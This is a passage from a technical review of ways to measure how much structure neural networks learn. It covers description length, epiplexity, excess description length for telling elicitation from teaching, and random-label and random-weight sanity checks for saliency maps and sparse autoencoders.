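| ConvNeXt, clean and poisoned, at the end of training | Poisoned | Clean |
| ResNet18, low and high learning rate | Low | High |
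| MNIST network with variational training, true and random labels | True | True |
| CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, true and random labels, best code | Random | True |

While a network is still improving its fit to useful data, more bits usually mean that it has learned more. When two networks fit the same number of training examples equally well, the one that needs more bits has probably relied more on memorising individual examples. This comparison requires equal numbers of examples because a network that fits a million photographs will need more bits than one that fits a thousand, and will normally be the better network.

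Someone who knows only how many bits are in two networks' weights cannot tell which network is more valuable. They would also need to know how well each one fits its training data and how much data there was. Even then, they could at best predict performance on new examples of the same kind.

A useful network can take fewer bits than a useless one that fits its own training data equally well. Scherlis and Belrose explain this with the volume hypothesis, which holds that network designs give simple functions much more room in weight space than complicated ones. If gradient descent is roughly unbiased among the regions that fit the data, it will usually end up in a large one, and networks in large regions tend to do well on new data. When the labels are random, no large region fits the data.

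Scherlis and Belrose's results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not establish it. They think the strictest version, in which training picks weights exactly in proportion to their prior probability and their fit, is likely to be false for real networks. They prefer a version that applies only between separate regions, and they say confirming or refuting any version will take more research.

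### Do the weights themselves become simpler?

A different approach measures how regular the pattern of trained weights is. In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) used networks whose weights can take only two values, so each layer is a grid of zeros and ones. They divided the grids into four-by-four blocks and looked up each block's estimated complexity, which is based on how easily small programs produce it. Repeated blocks added only a little to the total. For comparison, they calculated the entropy of the blocks, which depends only on how often each one occurs.

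Sakabe and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size on shrunken MNIST digits. In a medium-sized network, complexity and training loss fell together, with a correlation of 0.90 to 0.92 (ranges here are 95% confidence intervals). The correlation between entropy and training loss was only 0.69 to 0.74. The researchers take this as support for the idea that learning is a form of compression.

In a control experiment, Sakabe and colleagues replaced both the images and the labels with random values. If the complexity measure responded only to learned structure, its correlation should have disappeared. It was still 0.72 to 0.77, slightly below the 0.76 to 0.80 for entropy. Sakabe and colleagues stress that complexity lost its lead over entropy, which suggests that it responds to something in the real data. But because the correlation was at least 0.72 on pure noise, a fall in complexity during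 training does not by itself show that the network has learned anything general. Two quantities that both decline steadily over a run will correlate whatever the reason for their decline.

The control is also a weak test of memorisation. The network has 100 inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and ten outputs, so its roughly 3,900 two-valued weights can store at most about 3,900 bits. If the random training sets had 25,000 examples, like the MNIST ones, their labels contained about 83,000 bits. The network also has batch normalisation parameters that aren't limited to two values, but far too few to store the remaining bits, so it could have memorised only a small part of the labels.

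Complexity falls during training here, whereas the number of bits rose in the local-volume experiments, because the two measures have different starting points. A grid of random initial weights has no regularities, so its complexity starts high and the grid can only become more regular. Local volume measures behaviour relative to random weights, so it assigns few bits to a typical random network and adds bits for every departure from it.

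### Looking for the noise in the predictions

If the true labels are available, researchers can measure how much of the label noise shows up in the network's predictions, without examining the weights. Baygorrea and Gomes did this with a perceptron of 669,706 weights, trained on MNIST with a chosen share of the labels replaced by wrong ones. They calculated how much information the predictions give about the training label when the true class is already known. Dividing this by the total amount of noise gives a score from 0, when the predictions reflect none of the noise, to 1, when they reflect all of it.

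After 200 passes, the score on the training set was between 0.86 and 0.94. As a check, Baygorrea and Gomes gave the test images new wrong labels after training, so the network could not have learned those labels. The score on these images was between 0.014 and 0.031, which they attribute mostly to a known upward bias in the estimate. The score separates memorised noise from everything else very clearly.

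They also divide the information in the predictions into a part about the true class and a part about the noise. The table shows their figures converted to bits for all 60,000 training images.

| Share of labels replaced | Bits about the true class | Bits about the noise | Test accuracy after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 117,600 | 76,100 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 64,800 | 125,000 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 26,900 | 156,700 | 43.0% |
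| 80% | 3,800 | 168,600 | 20.0% |

The totals differ by only about 11%, from 172,400 bits to 193,700, while test accuracy falls from 85.5% to 20.0%. It would be hard to tell from the totals alone which network to use.

These figures are weaker evidence about the networks than they seem. By the end of training, the predictions almost match the training labels, so the two parts mostly reflect how the experimenters mixed those labels. Baygorrea and Gomes show that the noise score stays close to a lower bound they can calculate from training accuracy alone. The score also doesn't measure what the inner layers contain. When they drew every label at random from all ten classes, the network memorised 86% of the labels and got 10.1% of the test images right, but the score could not show whether the network's filters would help with another task.

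The timing is more informative, and it quantifies the pattern that Arpit and colleagues found. With 80% of the labels wrong, test accuracy peaked at 86.3% after about three passes through the training data, while the network took about 23 passes to memorise half of the wrong labels. An engineer needs the true label of every training image to track memorisation with the noise score, and would train on those labels if they were available.

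## Can the bits spent on noise be subtracted?

Even without knowing every training image's true label, an engineer can test the network on new examples, where memorised noise doesn't help. Two related measures that rely on this start with the length of the prequential code, in which the network predicts each label before training on it, and subtract the bits that a trained predictor would still need. The remainder should be the bits that went into learning something general.

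### Surplus description length

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) wrote *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* to help engineers choose between pretrained networks. A pretrained network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the engineer trains a small network on top of it. Whitney and colleagues consider the best representation to be the one from which the small network learns the task most efficiently.

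Code length alone is a poor guide to which representation is better, because the ranking can depend on the number of labels. In one example, each input is a string of bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd or even. One representation gives the label directly but is sometimes wrong. The other is the raw string, from which a learner can work out the secret positions after enough examples.

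Suppose the strings are 100 bits long and the noisy representation is wrong 10% of the time. With that representation, each label takes 0.47 bits, however many examples there are. With the raw strings, the labels take about 100 bits in total, because once the learner has found the secret positions, further labels take no bits. The noisy representation therefore gives the shorter code up to about 213 labels, after which the raw strings do.

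Whitney and colleagues therefore subtract the uncertainty that no predictor could remove. If L(i) is the average loss on new examples after training on i examples, and H is the unavoidable uncertainty per label, the surplus description length is

SDL = Σᵢ [ L(i) − H ],

where i runs from 1 to infinity. In the example H is zero, because the string determines the label. The surplus is about 100 bits for the raw strings, one for each position that might be secret, and infinite for the noisy representation.

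Nobody knows H for real photographs, so in practice the user chooses a loss that would be good enough and adds up only the loss above that level.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues replace the unknown H with a number that any engineer can measure, the test loss of the final network. For n training labels, the excess description length is

EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n · L_test.

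The sum is the prequential code length, calculated from the losses during the first pass through the data. Training may then continue for many more passes, and L_test is the test loss at the end. In the earlier toy case, four yes-or-no labels took 1.70 bits. If the final network needs 0.05 bits for each new label, the excess description length is 1.70 − 4 × 0.05 = 1.50 bits.

Donoway and colleagues also define the surplus for a finite dataset, replacing H with L*, the best loss that the network design can achieve. This surplus equals the excess plus n(L_test − L*), the extra bits that the final network uses on n new labels compared with the best possible network. The excess is therefore never larger than the surplus, and the two are equal if training finds the best possible network.

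The table compares three networks trained on 50,000 labels from ten equally common classes. All the figures are invented for illustration, on the assumption that the best possible network would need 0.1 bits per true label.

| Network | First-pass code length (bits) | Test loss (bits per label) | Excess (bits) | Surplus (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 45,000 | 0.4 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
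| Random labels, predictions kept uniform | 166,100 | 3.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Random labels, memorised in later passes | 166,100 | 10 | −333,900 | 0 |

For the first network, the final test loss accounts for 50,000 × 0.4 = 20,000 of the 45,000 bits, leaving 25,000. The second network needs as many bits for new labels as for the training labels, so nothing is left. For the third, 50,000 new labels would take 500,000 bits, three times as many as the training labels took.

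The surplus is the same for both networks trained on random labels because it depends on the first pass and the task, not on the final weights. It therefore cannot measure the value of a particular set of final weights.

### Do random labels always give zero?

Donoway and colleagues state that random labels give an expected excess of exactly zero. With k classes, no network can on average beat uniform guessing on random labels it has not yet trained on. Each label therefore takes at least log₂ k bits on average, both during the first pass and when the trained network is given new labels at the end.

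Given these two facts, the difference could still be positive or negative. To rule out negative values, the proof uses an earlier theorem, which assumes that no training step raises the expected loss on new examples. Memorisation can break this assumption, as Donoway and colleagues point out when they introduce it. They also note that the measure can turn negative when training harms generalisation. The claim that the measure is zero therefore holds for a network whose predictions stay uniform, or whose training stops before it memorises, but not for every network trained on random labels.

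A test loss of 10 bits is plausible. The earlier network that put 99% of its probability on an unrelated class had a test loss of 8.8 bits, and raising that share to 99.6% would bring the loss to 10. A network that fits its training labels very confidently may well be just as confident about new photographs.

The negative score also depends on how the two parties run the code. Donoway and colleagues use a version in which the network trains on each label once while the code length accumulates, which is too little training to memorise much. If the two parties instead trained to full memorisation before every new label, the training labels would also take about 10 bits each, and the excess would be close to zero again.

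Random labels can even give a positive score. Suppose an untrained network guesses so confidently that its loss averages 5 bits per label, and the loss then falls steadily to 3.32 bits over the first 1,000 labels and stays there. The excess is about 840 bits, although the network has learned only to be less confident. Donoway and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the initial network is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right.

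### What the subtraction leaves out

The difference between 0 and −333,900 in the table is mostly a difference in confidence, since both networks with random labels are right about one time in ten. Scaling down the third network's outputs until its predictions were nearly uniform would bring its score back to about zero without removing any memorised labels or filters.

Overconfidence can also reduce the excess to zero when a network has learned something. Suppose the network trained on true labels classifies 93% of new photographs correctly, but whenever it is wrong it gives the correct class a probability of 1 in 7,500. Its test loss is about 0.9 bits per photograph, and its excess is 45,000 − 45,000 = 0. Stopping training when the test loss is lowest avoids the problem, but the score then applies to that earlier version of the network.

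The excess description length also counts only what helps predict the labels. Maennel and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels can acquire filters that speed up later learning, but those filters add nothing to the score. The measure removes memorised noise, but it also removes the structure of the photographs when the labels are unrelated to it.

Another difficulty is that the excess depends on how fast the network learns. Donoway and colleagues compare two runs of gradient descent, one with a learning rate ten times lower than the other. If both eventually reach the same test loss, the slower run has the larger excess because it predicted badly for longer during the first pass. With the invented figures above, a slow run that needed 60,000 bits instead of 45,000 would have an excess of 40,000 bits instead of 25,000, even though its network predicts equally well.

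Part of the score reflects how inefficient the training was, which is a defect for anyone who wants to know what the weights are worth. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a feature, since training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. Their view is reasonable if the aim is to study training. They advise keeping the training method fixed when comparing scores.

### A few bits can bring a large gain

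The measure can also fail in the opposite way, by giving a small score to a very useful change. Donoway and colleagues consider the question "What is 2 + 2?" A language model might reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If it can produce all three, it needs only an example or two to learn which kind of answer the user wants.

In their general case, a learner considers m rules equally likely and then sees an example that only one of them fits. Its uncertainty about the rule falls by log₂ m bits, which they say can be far more than the information in the label itself. The argument doesn't quite work as they put it, because their formal result assumes that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that every label has equally many rules predicting it. Both can be true only if there are as many rules as labels, and then the label also carries log₂ m bits.

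A yes-or-no label can rule out 1,023 of 1,024 rules, but only if those 1,023 rules predicted the other answer. In that case, the learner had given the observed answer a probability of 1/1,024, so sending that answer takes 10 bits. Averaged over both answers, a label provides at most one bit about the rule.

The large gain comes instead from using the rule repeatedly. A pretrained network might sort photographs perfectly into ten groups but have no information about which group is called "frog" and which "truck". There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten names to ten groups. If the network assigns them equal probability, its training labels take log₂ 3,628,800, or 21.8 bits, however many photographs there are. Once it has learned all the names, its test loss is zero, so its excess is 21.8 bits.

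This network makes no mistakes on new photographs, while the network with an excess of 25,000 bits does. Yet this network's excess is more than a thousand times smaller, because it learned nearly everything in pretraining, before the count began. The excess description length measures what one stage of training added, but the value of the finished weights also depends on what they contained before that stage.

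The gain also depends on which new examples matter. If a rule saves 2 bits on each X-ray showing a rare disease, and one X-ray in a hundred shows it, the average saving is only 0.02 bits per X-ray, even though a hospital might buy the network specifically for those X-rays. Donoway and colleagues point out that a network may therefore get a low score despite a large improvement on a small part of the data.

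### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Donoway and colleagues developed the measure mainly to tell whether further training draws out an ability a language model already has, which they call elicitation, or teaches it a new one. Testing the model beforehand may not reveal which, because a model can have a hidden ability and still fail the test. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computation might be able to elicit a dangerous ability but not teach it.

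With elicitation, they expect the excess per training example to fall as the dataset grows, because the first few examples produce most of the effect. With teaching, they expect it to rise at first, because the model can't generalise until the examples cover enough parts of the skill.

A simple model of teaching has K separate concepts, each of which the learner acquires from a single example. Examples come from the concepts at random, and knowing a concept saves Δ bits on every later example of it. The expected excess after n examples is approximately

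KΔ [ 1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K) ].

The table applies this formula to 100 concepts that each save 3 bits.

| Training examples | Total excess (bits) | Excess per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 27 | 0.54 |
| 179 | 160 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 288 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 |

After ten examples the learner has seen about ten concepts, and most new examples are unfamiliar. The test loss is nearly as high as the loss during training, so subtracting it leaves very little. After 1,000 examples the learner has seen almost every concept, and further examples add almost nothing.

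A falling curve is not enough to show elicitation, because the smallest dataset in the experiment may already be past the peak. For example, the curve for the network that only had to learn ten names would rise briefly, over roughly the first ten photographs, and an experimenter who started with 100 would miss the rise.

Format can also distort the curve. A model may first learn to begin every reply with "The answer is", which lowers the loss quickly without improving the answers. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer. The distinction between format and answer seems to matter in practice, since Gan and Isola's mathematics scores rose partly through better formatting.

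Donoway and colleagues summarise a companion study of arithmetic and reasoning tasks, which used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. As the dataset grew, the excess per token fell steadily for elicitation but rose at first for teaching. When the researchers taught a model the skill beforehand, for example multiplication in a different notation, a teaching task became an elicitation task, and the information it needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is the strongest of these results because the researchers changed what the model knew rather than only comparing different tasks.

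The study also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the rest of the model fixed. Adapters began to do worse than full training when the excess passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. Donoway and colleagues have no theory that predicts these thresholds.

When the researchers shuffled the labels as a control, the excess fell to nearly zero. This agrees with the result for the second network in the earlier table. It is also consistent with the result for the third, whose score is negative only if it trains long enough to memorise the labels and become overconfident.

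### Structure for an observer with limited computation

Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, as the amount of structure a dataset contains for an observer with limited computation.

The idea has its origin in sophistication, which Koppel introduced in 1988. Sophistication splits the description of a string into a regular part and a random part. The regular part is a set of strings with something in common, and the random part says which member of the set the string is. In one version, the sophistication of a string x is

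min over S of { K(S) : K(x | S) > log₂ |S| − c }.

K(S) is the length of the shortest program that describes the set S, and |S| is the number of strings in it. The condition requires x to be a typical member of S, with no pattern that would shorten its description within S by more than c bits. For example, suppose a string has a million binary digits, where every second digit is 0 and the others are coin tosses. A short program can describe the set of all such strings, and identifying this one takes another 500,000 bits. The string therefore contains a lot of information but has low sophistication.

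If computation is unlimited, a short program could in principle regenerate AlphaZero's weights, so they might count as having hardly any structure. No one can show that a particular string has high sophistication either, because a theorem of Chaitin's implies that a given formal system cannot prove that a string's complexity exceeds a fixed limit. Finzi and colleagues say this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

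Simply adding a time limit to this definition doesn't help. A small program that runs any other program and stops it after a set time could then serve as the regular part for every string. All the remaining information would go into the random part, and every string would have about the same low sophistication.

Finzi and colleagues avoid this by describing a probability distribution over possible datasets instead of a single string. They consider programs that can calculate the probability of a dataset, and draw a dataset at random, within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises

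|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over datasets X. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), the information that still looks random within the time limit.

In the conditional version for photographs and labels, the program receives the photographs and predicts only the labels. The candidates below, again with invented figures, show how this works for 50,000 labels.

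| Program | Length (bits) | True labels given the program (bits) | Random labels given the program (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class has probability 1/10 | 100 | 166,100 | 166,100 |
| Small network | 10,000 | 60,000 | at least 166,100 |
| Larger, slower network | 25,000 | 20,000 | at least 166,100 |

If the time limit allows the larger network, it gives the smallest total for the true labels, 45,000 bits, of which 25,000 are epiplexity and 20,000 are entropy. If only the small network is fast enough, the epiplexity falls to 10,000 bits and the entropy rises to 60,000. For random labels, the one-line program is always best, so the epiplexity is about 100 bits. Memorising one set of labels does not help, because the average covers every set that might have been drawn, and a program that stores one set fails on the others.

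Computers usually draw random labels from a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short seed into a long sequence by a fixed calculation. The machine-learning library JAX, for example, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. The generator and seed together give a very short description of the labels, so the labels would be simple to an observer with unlimited computation. Finzi and colleagues prove that labels from a secure generator have almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer with a realistic time limit and no seed. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

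Finzi and colleagues showed this distinction in an experiment with cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each either on or off, that all change together according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps, using a dataset of 100 million tokens for each of three rules. With rule 15, the patterns were regular and the models soon predicted them almost perfectly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was low. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three datasets took the same amount of computation and nearly identical programs to produce, but only the rule 54 dataset contained much for a network to learn.

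Epiplexity is defined for a dataset and a computing budget, not for a particular network. If the labels are random, the conditional epiplexity is almost zero, but the epiplexity of the photographs can still be large. Neither number measures how much of the photographs' structure a given network has learned. Measuring this requires a description of the trained network, which the practical estimates also use.

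### Area under the loss curve

The simpler estimate again uses the prequential code. After training on M examples Z₀ to Z_{M−1}, the estimated length of the network is

Σᵢ [ log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ) ],

where Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on example i, and P_M is the final network. On a plot of loss against examples seen, this is the area under the curve and above the final loss. Data that a network learns at once give a small area, and so do data it can't learn at all.

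Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training many networks of different sizes for different lengths of time and looking for the one with the smallest sum of network length and remaining loss within the budget. This search makes the estimate less sensitive to a badly chosen learning rate than a single excess description length is.

The formula subtracts the final network's loss on the training examples, whereas the excess description length subtracts its loss on new ones. The two losses are usually close when a network sees each example only once, as in nearly all of Finzi and colleagues' experiments, but they warn that the difference could matter when a network overfits.

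Repeated passes over random labels show how much it could matter. The labels take 166,100 bits to encode in the first pass, but only about 725 bits once the network has memorised them. Under the formula, about 165,400 bits of memorised noise would then count as structure. With the invented test loss of 10 bits per label, the same network's excess description length is −333,900 bits.

Reading the area straight from a training log that covers many passes gives an even worse result, because the estimate then becomes another measure of training effort. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 3.32 bits to zero over 20 passes. The area is then about 1.66 million bits, ten times the information in the labels, and it would double if memorisation took twice as long.

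Even with a single pass, the method is a heuristic. Both code lengths are upper limits on shortest descriptions, and the difference between two upper limits is not necessarily an upper limit. The argument also does not guarantee that some program can produce the network within the time limit.

### A teacher and a student

The second estimate, based on what Finzi and colleagues call requential coding, gives an explicit description of a network. A teacher network generates labels or text, and a student network trains on them. The sender has the teacher, and both parties have identical copies of the student. The message is shorter because the receiver doesn't need any particular training example, and any typical output from the teacher will do.

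Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5. Sending one particular answer with the student's probabilities takes 1 bit. Sending a random draw from the teacher can take about 0.53 bits, plus a small overhead. The 0.53 bits are the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, the same quantity that gave the cost of the weights in the variational code. If teacher and student both give 0.5, the divergence is zero, so pure noise costs nothing. Adding up the divergences over the whole of training gives the length of the student:

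|P| ≈ Σᵢ KL( teacherᵢ ‖ studentᵢ ).

The teacher at each step is usually a version of a network saved while it trained on the real data. To keep the divergence small, Finzi and colleagues average recent versions of the teacher and stop updating it if it gets too far ahead of the student.

A teacher that had memorised random labels would still produce a long description. A student with uniform predictions would need about 3.3 bits to copy each memorised label, or about 166,000 bits for all of them. Minimising the total length excludes this student, because with a test loss of 10 bits it would need another 500,000 bits for new labels. A one-line program that gives every class a probability of 1/10 has a total length of only about 166,200 bits.

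The teacher–student method takes two to ten times as long as the area method. The area estimate is typically several times larger than the teacher–student estimate, but the two mostly rank similar datasets in the same order. Finzi and colleagues recommend the area method for rough comparisons, especially when a training run already exists, and the teacher–student method when accuracy matters.

### How structure grows with computation

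Finzi and colleagues also combined the area estimate with scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. With typical values for language models and a limited budget, epiplexity grows roughly as computation to the power 0.19, so ten times the computation yields only about 1.55 times as much structure.

If the dataset stays the same, the growth eventually reaches a limit. With the same values, a dataset ten times larger raises that limit about fivefold. This is perhaps the closest the theory comes to a conversion rate between effort and learned structure, but it assumes that the engineer always chooses the best network size and training length for the budget. It also relies on the area estimate and has the same weaknesses.

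More computation can even reduce the estimate. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final pattern directly with models that worked through the intermediate steps. With little computation, direct prediction was better, and its epiplexity rose as computation increased, probably because the models learned more about the shapes that move across the row and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better with a much shorter description. They had probably learned the simple rule and now had enough computation to apply it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues think this is uncommon for natural data, where the equivalent calculation would take more computation than anyone has.

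### Does more structure help with other tasks?

The most direct test of transfer used chess games from the website Lichess. Finzi and colleagues wrote out each game in two orders, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position before the moves. In the second order, a model has to infer how the players reached the position. This order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity.

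The researchers then trained both models further on two new tasks. The models did about equally well on chess puzzles, which require finding the best move. The model trained with the position first was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Both models had learned from the same games, so the order must account for the difference, but a single pair of orderings isn't enough to show that epiplexity was the reason.

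Finzi and colleagues compared text, chess and images using networks of up to 160 million weights and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then CIFAR-5M, a large collection of small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact values of pixels. The researchers then used published scaling laws to extend the comparison to a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations, about the computation used to train the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Language again had the most epiplexity and images the least.

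They suggest that this helps explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks. But researchers already knew that text transfers well, so the ranking fits a known fact and does not test a prediction. The ranking also depends on how the data are presented. Converting images into tokens that stand for larger features raised their estimated epiplexity considerably.

A method for choosing training data provides further evidence for the same conclusion. Adaptive Data Optimization, published by Jiang and colleagues in 2025, favours the parts of a dataset on which the loss is falling fastest. With a model of 1.3 billion weights trained on 125 billion tokens, it gave better results than ordinary sampling on a set of seven tasks and on two other collections of text. Finzi and colleagues calculated that it also gave higher epiplexity. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because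 choosing data with a fast-falling loss tends to enlarge the area under the curve whether or not the extra area causes the better results.

Whether a large area of this kind is good also depends on which stage of training it describes. Whitney and colleagues prefer a representation with a small surplus, because it leaves less to learn about the next task, while Finzi and colleagues prefer pretraining data with high epiplexity, because a network can learn more from them. These preferences are compatible because a network that has acquired a lot of useful structure in pretraining should need few bits later.

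The chess models also illustrate the warning from Finzi and colleagues that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its relevance to a particular task. The extra structure helped the models judge positions but not solve puzzles, so it would have had no value to someone who wanted a puzzle solver.

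## What do random-label controls show about interpretability methods?

A score in bits can show that a network has learned something, but not what. Finzi and colleagues had to try their chess models on new tasks to discover that one was better at judging positions. Interpretability researchers look inside the network instead, and their methods usually produce something that looks meaningful, such as a highlighted photograph, a list of concepts or a high accuracy score. A control that randomizes part of the setup, such as the labels, tests whether that result depends on learning. If a method gives much the same output for a network that has learned nothing general, the output is not evidence of learned content.

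Three controls are in common use, and they answer different questions.

| Control | What the researcher randomises | What an unchanged result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on random labels | The training labels | The result does not depend on how inputs relate to labels |
| Network with random weights | Some or all of the weights | The result does not depend on what training put into those weights |
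| Probe trained on random labels | The labels given to the probe, while the network stays as it is | The score reflects what the probe can memorise |

Passing a random-label control proves much less than failing one. A program that turned a network's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass without explaining any network, because the pattern would be different for each one.

### Saliency maps

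A saliency map marks the parts of an input that mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

where x is the image and S is the network's score for a class. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Other methods modify this. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, and integrated gradients does something similar while averaging over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions.

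In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues adapted Zhang and colleagues' experiment to test these methods. They shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and trained networks until the networks got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then made saliency maps for the same test images with these networks and with networks trained on the true labels. They compared the maps by ranking the pixels in each by importance and calculating the correlation between the rankings, once using signed values and once using absolute values.

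When a network was trained on shuffled labels, its plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but its guided backpropagation map still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. In the gradient-times-input and integrated gradients maps, many signs changed but the digit was still easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

The digit remains visible because the background pixels of an MNIST image are zero, and multiplying them by the gradient gives zero whatever the network has learned. Only the strokes can have other values, so the product would show the outline of the digit even if the gradients were random.

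In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of an Inception network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks. The guided backpropagation maps did not change, even when no trained weights were left. With integrated gradients, a bird in one photograph was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomised, although the correlation that took signs into account had dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

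Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no network or training. The researchers showed why, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the map is flat there, but it changes at an edge, so the edge shows up even when the filter is random.

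However, a map that stays the same when the labels are shuffled is not always wrong. A network that memorises shuffled labels for MNIST can tell thousands of digits apart only by their strokes, because the backgrounds are blank. An accurate map would therefore highlight the strokes, as it would for a network trained on the correct labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) requires that maps for a network trained on shuffled labels not highlight the parts that matter for the original task. This requirement seems too strict for images that contain only one object.

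*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) avoids the problem by using images that contain several objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network is trained to identify the digit and another to identify the shape, so a good map should highlight different places for each. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, and their maps also differed from those of a network with random weights. Guided backpropagation's failure in 2018 may therefore have been partly due to the images.

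Most of these saliency methods are almost a decade old, but researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes an image classifier with built-in explanations, also randomises the layers one after another and finds that the maps change a lot. The weight test takes less computation than the label test, which requires training a second network to memorise random labels.

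### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

For language models, a widely used method is the sparse autoencoder. Each layer of a language model turns a token into a list of numbers, the activation x. The autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ.

Each dictionary entry dⱼ is a list of numbers as long as x, and nearly all of the amounts zⱼ are zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each entry, or latent, stands for one concept that the model uses. To identify the concept, they give a second language model passages in which the latent is active and ask it for a description. They then score the description by how well it predicts where the latent is active in other text.

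In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version was the ordinary trained model, and another was the same model before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. To check the scoring, they also gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of every token.

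The study scored descriptions for 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. When the input was noise, the scores were close to chance, so the scoring method can detect meaningless latents.

A random network can contain interpretable concepts because the text already has structure before it enters the network. A given word is absent from most sentences, so a list of which words are present is sparse. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is sparse. If a layer multiplies x by random weights W, the result is (WD)z. The dictionary changes from D to WD, but the sparse amounts z stay the same, and an autoencoder can still be used to look for them. In small experiments, networks with random weights preserved this sparsity and perhaps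 increased it, though Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result. A latent that is active only on the word "serendipitous" gets a high score because its description is correct, but the network needs no training to produce it.

They did find that the entropy of a latent's activity over different tokens separates the trained networks from the random ones. This entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token and rises as the activity spreads over more. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy alone is not enough, because the noise inputs produced it too. A latent is more convincing if its activity spreads over many tokens and a short description still predicts it.

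The result doesn't hold everywhere. Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of single-layer language models and one of chess, in which trained networks clearly did better than random ones. They claim only that the average score cannot show whether autoencoders find anything extra in trained models.

A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), randomises parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model and prevents them from learning. The experiments mainly use a trained model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. One version freezes the dictionary entries at their random initial values. Another freezes the encoder, which determines what activates each latent. A softer version lets the dictionary entries move but keeps their cosine similarity to the starting values at or above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means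 unrelated.

The soft version did almost as well as a fully trained autoencoder. Its descriptions scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one, and it reproduced 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

The soft version can learn more than its name suggests, however. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. An entry that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction, including that of a real feature. The strictly random versions are a better control, and they show that some scores do respond to learning. They reproduced only 58% and 60% of the variation. With a random dictionary, the autoencoder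 also scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test of editing facts in the model, against 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. Yet it equalled the fully trained autoencoder, at 0.70, on a test of whether a single latent can pick out a concept such as the sentiment of a review, so that score hardly responds to learning.

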